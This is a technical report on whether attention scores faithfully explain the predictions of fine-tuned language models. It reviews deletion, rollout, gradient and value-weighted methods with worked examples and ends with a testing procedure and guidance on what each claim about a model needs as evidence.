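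For their other baseline, they trained eight models per dataset with different random seeds and compared the attention scores. On SST, the scores were surprisingly similar across seeds, so the very different scores that Jain and Wallace had found were well outside the normal range. On Diabetes, attention for patients without the disease varied a lot between seeds, which makes the artificial alternatives for those texts less remarkable.

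Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the recurrent models' attention scores would be useful to another model, by imposing them on a simple network that processes each word separately. On Diabetes this network reached an F1 score of 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own attention and 0.404 with uniform attention. On IMDb the figures were 0.905, 0.888 and 0.863. The scores therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't prove that the recurrent model's own answers depended on those words.

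Training can also make attention look uninformative without changing predictions much, according to research summarised in *Enjoy the Salience* (2021).

### Removing the items with the highest scores

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, checking only whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer itself, regardless of what earlier layers had mixed into them. They set an item's score to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the rest of the model again. Most of the results they discuss in detail come from a recurrent model that attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, of which there are usually ten or fewer.

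They compared removing the sentence with the highest score with removing a random one, on four datasets with five or ten classes:

- In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, only the removal of the top sentence changed the decision.
- In under 3%, only the removal of the random sentence did.
- In 84% to 90%, neither did.

Attention was clearly better than chance at finding a sentence that affected the prediction, but in most texts, removing the sentence the model attended to most left the prediction unchanged. Redundancy probably explains much of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

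Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention score. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. That fits the high correlations that Jain and Wallace found when each word was processed separately.

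Most of the models in all three studies were recurrent, and none was a fine-tuned transformer. They had one or two attention layers, trained from scratch. Serrano and Smith warn that attention with many heads may behave differently. Transformer attention scores may explain predictions less well because every layer mixes information between tokens, which makes a late score harder to trace to a word. But they may also explain predictions better, since attention is a transformer's only route for passing information between tokens and its predictions are therefore more likely to depend on it.

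### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suspected that the negative results were specific to classifying single texts. They made attention uniform, either for both training and testing or only for testing, and in another version shuffled the learned scores at test time. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, or in BLEU points for translation:

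| Task | Normal score | Uniform throughout | Uniform in testing | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN (questions about articles) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k (English-German translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

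Their explanation starts from how these models compute an attention logit. For a single text, the logit of word i depends only on that word's vector h_i and on learned parameters W, b and c:

logit_i = c · tanh(W h_i + b)

In tasks with one text, attention works like a gate that turns each word up or down without comparing it with anything else. When there are two texts, a word's attention logit also depends on the content of the other text. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in tasks with two texts but not in tasks with one.

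The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a gate can still determine which words get through. The large drops on SNLI also have a simpler cause. In these models, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the words in the first sentence, and the second sentence affects the answer only through the attention scores. With uniform attention, the classifier gets no information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, which is about chance for three classes. Attention is indispensable in such a model, but that doesn't establish that the highest-scoring words were responsible for the answer.

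Attention scores that look plausible to people can easily mislead. In a test on film reviews, annotators judged the three highest-scoring words relevant in 84% of cases, and the model was right 91% of the time. After Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the scores, the highest-scoring words rarely made sense, but the model was still right 84% of the time. On a question-answering task, however, shuffling cut correct answers from 98% to 24%.

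Shuffling fine-tuned BERT's attention scores in more and more layers reduced accuracy substantially, on single texts as well as pairs. The gate argument doesn't apply to BERT, because BERT computes separate scores for each token over all the others. This result rules out the idea that BERT's attention is dispensable, but it is much weaker evidence that a heatmap explains a prediction. A heatmap usually shows only a few rows of scores, while shuffling whole layers disrupts everything that attention does, including the mixing that gives words their meaning in context.

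### What attention scores leave out

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, approached the dispute mathematically. They studied a transformer small enough to write out in full, with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output, but no residual connections or feed-forward network. With a single head, its output is:

f = Σ αₜ (vₜ · w)

Here αₜ is the attention score that CLS gives to token t, vₜ is the token's value vector, and w is the weight vector of the output layer. The model classifies a text as positive if f is above zero. The gradient of f with respect to the vector of token t, written in this report's notation, is:

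gradient = αₜ [ W_V w + ((vₜ − v̄) · w / √d) W_K q ]

Here v̄ is the head's output (the weighted average of the value vectors), q is the query of CLS, and d is the dimension of the keys. The first term in the brackets measures how a change to the word would alter what the word passes on. The second measures how the change would alter the attention the word receives, and which other words would lose or gain attention as a result. With several heads, the model's gradient is the average of this expression over the heads.

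Both terms are multiplied by αₜ, so some correlation between gradients and attention is to be expected. But everything inside the brackets is missing from a heatmap. In the earlier example of "the plot drags", suppose that CLS gives the three words the scores 0.140, 0.284 and 0.576, and that w is (1, −2):

| Token | Attention score | Value | Value · w | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.140 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.280 |
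| plot | 0.284 | (0, 1) | −2 | −0.568 |
| drags | 0.576 | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The output is −0.288, so the verdict is negative. "Drags" has the highest attention score but contributes nothing to the output, because the output layer cancels its value vector. "Plot" makes the output negative, while "the" pushes it towards positive. Attention scores are always positive, so a heatmap can't show that these two words have opposite effects. The gradient for "drags" still isn't zero, because more attention to "drags" would leave less for "plot" and move the output towards positive.

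Lopardo and colleagues also derived what LIME would report. LIME replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the results. For a long text in which every word is different, the importance it assigns to a word is approximately:

importance ≈ 1.5 × (αₜ vₜ · w − αₕ vₕ · w)

The index h stands for the placeholder that replaces the word in its position. LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's, and a word that contributes about as much as the placeholder gets a value near zero, however high its attention score.

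The analysis is exact only for this small model, and gradients and LIME have their own faults. But attention heatmaps also leave out steps in larger models. Any transformer multiplies its attention scores by value vectors and then processes the result further, and deeper models have many more of these steps.

### Deletion tests on transformers

If value vectors matter this much, a measure that includes them should rank tokens by importance better than attention scores alone. *Contribution Weights* (2026) tested this on language models by removing tokens and measuring how much worse the models predicted text, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its measure combines each attention score with the size and direction of what the token adds to the head's output. The combined measure predicted token importance better than raw attention scores for every model, dataset and removal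 rate tested.

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), LIME did best on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Attention came third on sufficiency (0.11) and second on comprehensiveness (0.28). The study also used explanations to train student models to imitate a teacher model, and attention helped the most. This fits the split that DeYoung and colleagues found on film reviews between the deletion tests and agreement with human annotators. Attention seems better at pointing to words that are useful for the task than at identifying the words that a particular prediction depended on.

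### Increasing attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya added a fixed amount to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of small language models. They then measured whether the models' use of context deteriorated less with distance.

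The average attention score at the targeted positions rose by 16% to 24%. This is a relative increase, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B, and not a share of all attention. The models' behaviour changed little or inconsistently:

- GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement.
- OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect near zero.
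- Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two seeds.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and doesn't control it, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They checked only tokens five positions back to see whether adding 2 to the logits increased attention, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The increase they found is also suspiciously small, since adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its score by 7.4 relative to the tokens left alone. The scores before the boost are almost the same as the averages for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have included tokens that received no boost.

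In another experiment by Dangal and Shakya, the models had to pick out one invented name among four. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention had fallen by 82% over that distance in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in Llama-3.2-1B, so the model that kept a larger share of its attention also retrieved the right name more often. This is arguably evidence that attention tracks retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya say the result contradicts what attention would predict.

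Even a clean null result would leave attention heatmaps largely untested, because pushing every head towards commas and prepositions doesn't show whether the words a model normally attends to drive its answers. The study also used only base models, so it provides no evidence about fine-tuning.

### Repeated words in base and instruction-tuned models

The closest thing to a comparison before and after fine-tuning is an August 2026 study of repeated words. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested 15 models from five families, seven of them base models and eight instruction-tuned. The models had to classify words such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each word came up four times, with between 1 and 15 other words in between, and the earlier answers stayed in the context. The outcome was the change in this margin from the first appearance to the last:

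margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

Repetition raised the margin by 5.04 to 6.89 in the base models. In the instruction-tuned models the change ranged from −4.14 to 3.80, and two of them did worse after repetition.

Ren and Wang then measured how much attention the last token paid to the word's earlier appearances, relative to an even spread. In the base models, more attention went with a significantly larger benefit from repetition. In the instruction-tuned models there was almost no relationship, with correlations below 0.12 in size. They also switched off the ten heads whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted the benefit:

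| Model | Benefit, all heads active | Ten selected heads off | Ten random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 2.05 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

The selected heads accounted for 62% and 67% of the benefit in the base models but only 4% and 7% in the tuned ones. The smaller benefit in the tuned models can't explain this difference, because each percentage is a share of that model's own benefit.

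This could mean that fine-tuning made attention a less reliable explanation, but there are at least three other possibilities. One is that the tuned models may have used the earlier answers through attention that the measure didn't include, since it counted only the positions of the repeated word. Both kinds of model evidently relied on those answers. When Ren and Wang replaced them with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the benefit of repetition, and seven of the eight tuned models did worse than without repetition.

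The selection of heads may also have favoured the base models. If attention to earlier appearances hardly predicts the benefit in a tuned model, the ten "best" heads in that model are chosen almost arbitrarily, and switching them off should do little even if other heads are important.

The tuned and base models also differed in more than their training, because only the tuned models received their prompts in a chat format. The developers of the five families used different methods, and Ren and Wang acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference training.

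The study is a good reason not to assume that a link between attention and behaviour survives instruction tuning. But it covers only one effect of one kind of token, so it doesn't show that attention maps in general become less faithful.

### Swapping attention between two stages of training

In an October 2026 experiment, attention still strongly influenced behaviour after several stages of fine-tuning. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how often models abandon a correct answer when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They compared a model after preference training with the same model after the reinforcement learning that followed. The hint usually influenced the later version more.

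They then ran each version with the attention maps that the other had produced for the same prompt, in six middle layers, and left all its own weights in place. They measured how much of the difference between the versions this swap removed:

M = (effect after swap − effect before swap) / (other version's effect − effect before swap)

For example, if the hint raises the probability of the wrong answer by 0.20 in one version and by 0.30 in the other, an M of 0.65 means that giving the first version the second's attention increases the hint's effect from 0.20 to 0.265. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, M was between 0.61 and 0.73, whichever version received the other's attention.

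In each model, swaps in 20 random sets of six layers stayed below 0.3. These sets excluded the layers that Gupta and colleagues already knew to be important. In an earlier round, some random sets in Tulu had moved 63% to 74% of the difference because they happened to include a layer with a key head. So the six middle layers are not the only place where the difference can arise. Still, much of the change in behaviour passed through attention, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning generally disconnects attention from behaviour.

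This doesn't make the heatmap trustworthy. During reinforcement learning, OLMo-2's attention to the text of the hint fell even though the hint became more influential, while certain heads paid more attention to the letter of the suggested option. A developer who had coloured only the hint text would have concluded that the model was relying on the hint less. The swap also transferred complete attention maps from six layers, and those maps could well matter as a whole even if the highest score doesn't mark the most important word.

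### Attention that stays the same while behaviour changes

In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) compared attention and behaviour in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model a few solved examples before each question, with either correct or mixed-up labels, and measured the distance between the last token's attention in the two prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1.414, the distance was 0.516 in the pre-trained model and 0.500 after 5,000 steps of full fine-tuning, so by this measure fine-tuning seemed to have changed almost nothing.

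The model's answers may have changed more than the attention measure did. On a task with arbitrary labels, the pre-trained model was right 30.6 percentage points more often with correct examples than with mixed-up ones. After fine-tuning, the gap was 18.8 points. The confidence intervals overlap (23.1 to 37.9 and 11.5 to 26.0), so the drop isn't certain. If it is real, the attention measure would not have revealed it.

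He and Hu trained a copy of the model to maximise the attention measure, which reached 1.413, almost the maximum. On a harder set of questions, the gap between correct and mixed-up examples stayed near zero, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell to 27.9%, not far above chance. They take this as proof that attention can respond to examples without the model using them. However, the same copy had the largest gap of all, 35.2 points, on the arbitrary-label task, which makes the case less clear-cut. Even so, an attention measure evidently needs a behavioural test alongside it.

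### A test to run before and after fine-tuning

Since the published results depend so much on the task and the model, a developer has to test the model in question. The following procedure takes little computing time for a model the size of BERT:

1. Create a fair "before" model. For a classifier, freeze the pre-trained layers and train only the output layer. For a language model, use the base version and give both versions the same plain-text prompts.
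2. Decide in advance which layers and heads the heatmap will show and how to combine them. Choose at least 100 texts that neither model has trained on and that both classify the same way.
3. Make the attention scores in those layers uniform. If the predictions hardly change, the heatmap can't explain them, and there is no need to continue.
4. Rank the tokens by attention, by gradient times input, and at random. Compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness for each ranking. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six such metrics and found these two the most diagnostic, as well as quicker to compute.
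5. In the chosen heads, set the attention to the top word to zero, rescale the other scores and record the change in the prediction. Do the same for a random word. Unlike deletion, this leaves the text intact.
6. Repeat the fine-tuning and the tests with several seeds.

The raw deletion scores of the two models aren't directly comparable, because a fine-tuned model is often more confident and has further to fall. It is better to compare how far each ranking is ahead of the random one. Suppose the comprehensiveness scores are:

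| Model | Attention | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Attention's score has risen slightly after fine-tuning, but its lead over the random ranking has dropped from 0.12 to 0.07, while the gradient's lead has grown from 0.17 to 0.25. Attention's lead was 71% of the gradient's before fine-tuning and is 28% after. If this happens with every seed, fine-tuning has probably made attention a worse guide to this model's predictions. When both leads shrink, a more likely reason is that the fine-tuned model can use many redundant words, so deleting a few of them makes little difference.

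## Choosing what to report for a fine-tuned model

A developer who has run these tests still has to decide what to show users. A raw attention score supports a statement about where a head attends. To say that a word mattered to the prediction, the developer needs to delete or mask the word and measure what happens. Between these two lie several cheaper measures, which differ in the fine-tuning changes they can miss:

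| Measure | Cost for n tokens | Circuits it reflects | Fine-tuning changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted scores | One run of the model | Query-key, and the size of what the output-value circuit passes on | A value vector that changes direction, or a change in later layers |
| Attention rollout | One run, then multiplying the maps | Query-key only | Any change to W_V or W_O that leaves the scores alone |
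| Attention times gradient | One run and one gradient calculation | Both, for one layer at a time | A change in which words determine the scores |
| Deletion | n + 1 runs | Both, together with the rest of the model | A change in how the model uses words that others can replace |

If fine-tuning trained only the output layer, raw scores, value-weighted scores and rollout would be unchanged, even if accuracy had risen from chance to 90%.

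### Weighting scores by the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply each attention score α by the length of the vector that the head would pass on from that token:

weighted score = ‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x is the token's incoming vector and b_V is a learned constant. In the worked example, "the plot drags", the transformed vectors have lengths 2, 1 and 2.24. Multiplying the attention scores of 0.140, 0.284 and 0.576 by these lengths gives weighted scores of 0.280, 0.284 and 1.288. "The" has about half the attention score of "plot" but contributes almost as much to the head's output.

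Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to pre-trained BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The results differed most from raw scores for SEP. The more attention a head gave to SEP, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the short vectors largely cancelled out the high scores. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although both received similar attention scores. Weighting the scores by vector length should therefore reduce the highlighting of separators and words like "the". Fine-tuning can change these lengths, so the developer has to recompute them for the fine-tuned model.

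The weighted score still ignores direction. In the small classifier of the previous section, "drags" would have the highest weighted score of the three words even though it contributes nothing to the output. Direction also matters when combining heads. If two heads pass on the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from the same word, the lengths add up to 2 but the vectors add up to zero, so it is better to add the heads' vectors before measuring the length.

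### Attention rollout

Rollout tries to trace a late score back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the maps of all heads in a layer, mix the result equally with the identity matrix I to allow for the residual connection, and multiply the layers together:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I
R(layer l) = Â(layer l) × R(layer l − 1)

Suppose that in the second layer, CLS gives "drags" 0.6 and "plot" 0.4. In the first layer, the position of "drags" gave 0.8 to "plot" and 0.2 to itself, while "plot" and CLS attended only to themselves. After mixing with I, the second-layer row for CLS is 0.5 for CLS, 0.3 for "drags" and 0.2 for "plot". The first-layer row for "drags" is 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for "plot". The rollout scores are then:

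drags: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
plot: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.32

"Plot" overtakes "drags" because much of what CLS read at the position of "drags" had come from "plot".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. The last layer's raw scores had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout reached 0.71. However, the first layer's raw scores reached 0.69, so most of the gain may come from using scores that still belong to identifiable words.

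Rollout's advantage over raw attention almost disappeared in a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2. On 100 texts, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Wu and Ong's attention tracing, which resembles rollout without the residual connections, was similarly close to random in their deletion tests on BERT.

Rollout's fixed share of 0.5 is a weakness when comparing models before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning doubled W_O, attention would contribute twice as much relative to the residual connection, but rollout would stay the same. Rollout also does not depend on the class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so it gives the same picture for "positive" as for "negative". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as describing the multiplied maps,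 not how the model's vectors develop.

Rollout is even riskier in models that generate text, where tokens can attend only to earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema expect a bias towards the first tokens unless the calculation corrects for this. *AtMan* (2023) introduces a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect. The paper also applied rollout to a generative model and found large artefacts at the last two image patches. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision in locating the relevant text was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan.

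### Attention times gradient

A gradient adds the information about direction that the value-weighted score lacks. For the output y (usually the logit of the predicted class), the score of token t is:

score = αₜ × ∂y/∂αₜ

In the small classifier, this gives exactly the contributions calculated earlier, including their signs and the zero for "drags". The measure also responds to changes in later layers, since the gradient passes through them. This fits Serrano and Smith's finding that gradients with respect to attention scores ranked items better than the scores did.

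The zero for "drags" is still easy to misread, because this gradient measures the effect of changing one score while the others stay fixed. But if the developer set the score of "drags" to zero and rescaled the others, the output would go from −0.288 to −0.679.

In a deep model, the developer also has to choose one layer or combine several. Relevance propagation can combine them, as can rollout, and *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads in rollout for image models. Another option is to leave attention out and multiply each word's input vector by its gradient. Wu and Ong found that this worked about as well as relevance propagation in deletion tests, and that its scores had correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 between two differently initialised models.

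### Deletion, and training a model to tolerate it

The most direct measure is leave-one-out, which deletes each token in turn. A text of 20 tokens takes 21 runs, including one on the full text. This is practical for BERT but not for a long prompt to a large language model. Leave-one-out measures a word's total effect on the answer, so it can't show whether fine-tuning changed the query-key circuit or the output-value circuit. It also misses redundancy. If "dull" and "drags" are each enough for a negative verdict, deleting only one of them leaves the verdict negative.

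The other old objection is that a text with missing words may be unlike the model's training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) addresses this during fine-tuning by replacing a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, with BERT's mask token in half of each batch. In tests on 16 datasets with RoBERTa, this didn't reduce ordinary performance, though training took up to about twice as many passes and sometimes failed to converge on artificial tasks. A statistical check found that masked texts were consistently similar to the training data only after this kind of fine-tuning.

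They then masked words in the order given by nine measures and compared the loss of performance with random masking. On SST-2, where 0 means no better than random, the results included:

| Measure | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging masking order | 187% |
| Masking one word at a time | 171% |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 106% |
| Gradient size | 40% |
| Input times gradient, without sign | 24% |
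| Input times gradient, with sign | −12% |

Values can exceed 100% because a signed measure can rank the supporting words first, and masking those words can push the model towards the opposite answer. The comparison favours the two masking methods, which use the same operation as the test, and it doesn't include attention scores. It is still a good reason for developers to fine-tune with masking if they expect to explain the model later. A developer whose model is already in use would have to replace it with one fine-tuned this way.

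Fine-tuning can change even valid deletion scores in a way that misleads readers. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three language models with LoRA on cybersecurity texts. They gave the models questions with six passages, three of which came from those texts, and ranked the passages with four removal-based methods. The overlap between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.3.

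Trinh and colleagues consider the changed scores unfaithful, because a passage can support an answer even when the model already knows the fact. The low scores are correct in a narrower sense, since removing the passage doesn't change the answer. Deletion can show only that the model would have given the same answer without the passage, so it would be a mistake to tell a user that the passage is irrelevant.

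### Learning which heads predict deletion effects

For long prompts, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use attention to predict what deletion would show. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ and adds up the heads' attention to a source s, which can be a word, a sentence or a passage:

score(s) = Σ θₕ × attentionₕ(s), summed over all heads in all layers

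The coefficients were learned by removing random halves of the sources from 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half as long as a single run.

AT2 consistently did better than gradients and the plain average of all heads, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average was quite inaccurate. It did about as well as removing parts of each new text at least 32 times. AT2 has to be trained first, but after about 2,000 texts it takes less computation in total than the removal method. For a classifier of short reviews, removing parts of the text is simpler.

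The result partly supports using attention to explain the model, because a weighted combination of heads can predict deletion effects even where their average can't. But the coefficients reflect the output-value circuit only as it was when AT2 learned them. If further fine-tuning changes what a head passes on, its old coefficient may be wrong even though its attention map looks the same, so the developer should relearn the coefficients for each fine-tuned model.

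The choice of test also affects which method scores best. In *Tokengeist* (2026), attention located the relevant part of a conversation with an AI agent better than ContextCite, a method based on removal. On one dataset, attention had F1 scores of 45.7 to 48.2, compared with 40.0 to 40.6 for ContextCite, and needed one run of the model instead of 64. This test measures whether a method finds the source of a piece of text, not whether the answer would change without it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns the importance of a model's internal components, similarly found that its scores did best on the kind of intervention used to train them. A report should therefore name the intervention used to train any learned score.

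### Models trained to report what they used

Developers can train a model to explain its answers accurately, instead of trying to explain the model after training. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained language models to end each answer with a line naming the information they relied on, or "none". To find the correct label, they asked the same question four times without the information, such as an answer suggested by the user. If the model had adopted the suggestion but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats, they counted the suggestion as influential. They then corrected the final line of each answer and used LoRA to fine-tune the model on its own answers with the corrected lines.

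The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model names and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. Chance is 0.50:

| Model | All answers | Only answers that match the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.49 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.64 → 0.74 |

The last column is more informative. A trivial rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76 to 0.89 on all answers, but it is at chance when every answer matches. The trained models score above chance in that case, so they have learned something about when a suggestion affected the answer. Eleven frontier models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions with user suggestions.

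The training has to cover the kinds of information the model will meet. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions, its accuracy for tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training it to admit in its written reasoning that the information had influenced it didn't help the user either, because its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer. Across six kinds of information, the fully trained version was still wrong in about one case in six.

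Steerling-8B is a language model with explanations built in during pre-training. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it learns by filling in masked tokens, so a developer can mask a word to measure its influence without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. The model's last step splits each output logit exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. This split covers only the step from concepts to output, so it doesn't show which words activated a concept. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. For a developer with an existing fine-tuned model, masking during fine-tuning is more practical.

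### Showing many models instead of one heatmap

A developer can also retrain the model with different seeds and show how much the explanation varies. For models the size of BERT, the amount of computing is manageable. Testing 25 models on 100 texts of 20 tokens takes 52,500 runs, and storing 25 full copies in 32-bit precision takes about 11 gigabytes. Retraining takes more computing, because some of the retrained models won't be equivalent. For a large language model, even five LoRA runs may take too much computing.

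Results from many models are also harder to read. With 25 models, a 20-word review has 500 scores, too many to print. A display could colour each word by its median deletion effect and mark the words that rank in the top three in nearly every model. Even then, a reader may think a wide range in a word's scores means that the deployed model is unsure about the review, when it actually means that other training runs would have produced models that use the review differently.

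A short note on how often other runs agreed is probably enough for someone who only wants to know why the deployed model rejected their application.

### An invented case from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes BERT on film reviews with five seeds, masking random words in half of each batch, and deploys the first model. That model classifies "The cast is charming but the plot drags" as negative with a probability of 0.91.

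The heatmap shows the CLS row of the last layer, averaged over its 12 heads. CLS and SEP receive 58% of the attention, so the developer leaves them out and rescales the rest. For the five words with the highest scores, the measures are:

| Word | Attention score | Value-weighted share | Attention times gradient for "negative" | Probability of "negative" with the word masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
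| drags | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| but | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| charming | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.6 | 0.97 |
| plot | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| cast | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.0 | 0.90 |

"Drags" is the darkest word in the heatmap, and masking it reverses the model's prediction. The heatmap is less helpful for the other words. "But" is second-darkest, although its value vector is short and masking it has a modest effect. "Charming" is third-darkest, but it counts against the prediction, since the model becomes more confident without it.

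The developer then compares the maps with those of the pre-trained model on 200 reviews. With special tokens left out, the average cosine similarity is 0.94 in the first eight layers and 0.63 in the last layer. In the last layer's CLS row, the share of attention on sentiment words rises from 0.18 to 0.37. In a copy trained on random labels, that share reaches only 0.21, so the increase is probably related to learning sentiment.

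The five models have accuracies between 92.8% and 93.6% on 1,000 test reviews. The equivalence test gives a z of 1.0, well below 1.96. All five classify the review as negative, but "drags" has the highest attention score in three of them and "but" has the highest in the other two. In all five, masking "drags" lowers the probability by 0.31 to 0.47, more than masking any other word.

One review could be a lucky case, so the developer repeats the masking test on 100 others. Masking the word with the highest attention score lowers the deployed model's confidence by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random word and 0.23 for the word with the highest attention times gradient. Attention is better than chance in this model, but a better measure is available at little extra cost. If the developer still wants to show the heatmap, an honest caption would be:

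> Colours show average last-layer attention from CLS, excluding special tokens, which received 58% of the total. They do not measure a word's influence on the prediction. In a separate test, masking "drags" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.91 to 0.48, the largest drop from masking any single word.

The developer could add that "drags" also had the largest effect in the four other training runs. The caption shouldn't say that the model weighed the acting against the plot and found the plot more important. To support that claim, the developer would first have to swap the two halves of many such reviews and check whether the verdict still matches the half after "but". The developer would then have to intervene inside the model, for example by replacing the attention of particular heads, to test whether those heads produce the effect.

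### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "This head looks here" | The head's attention score on this text, with the share that goes to special tokens |
| "Fine-tuning made this head look here" | The same texts in both models, several seeds, and a control copy trained on random labels |
| "This head passes on a lot from this position" | A value-weighted score |
| "This word mattered to this prediction" | Masking or deletion in the deployed model, compared with random words |
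| "Models trained this way rely on this kind of word" | The same deletion test on about 25 equivalent models and 50 to 100 texts |
| "The model reasons this way" | Correct predictions about how it answers altered texts, and interventions on the parts that supposedly do the reasoning |
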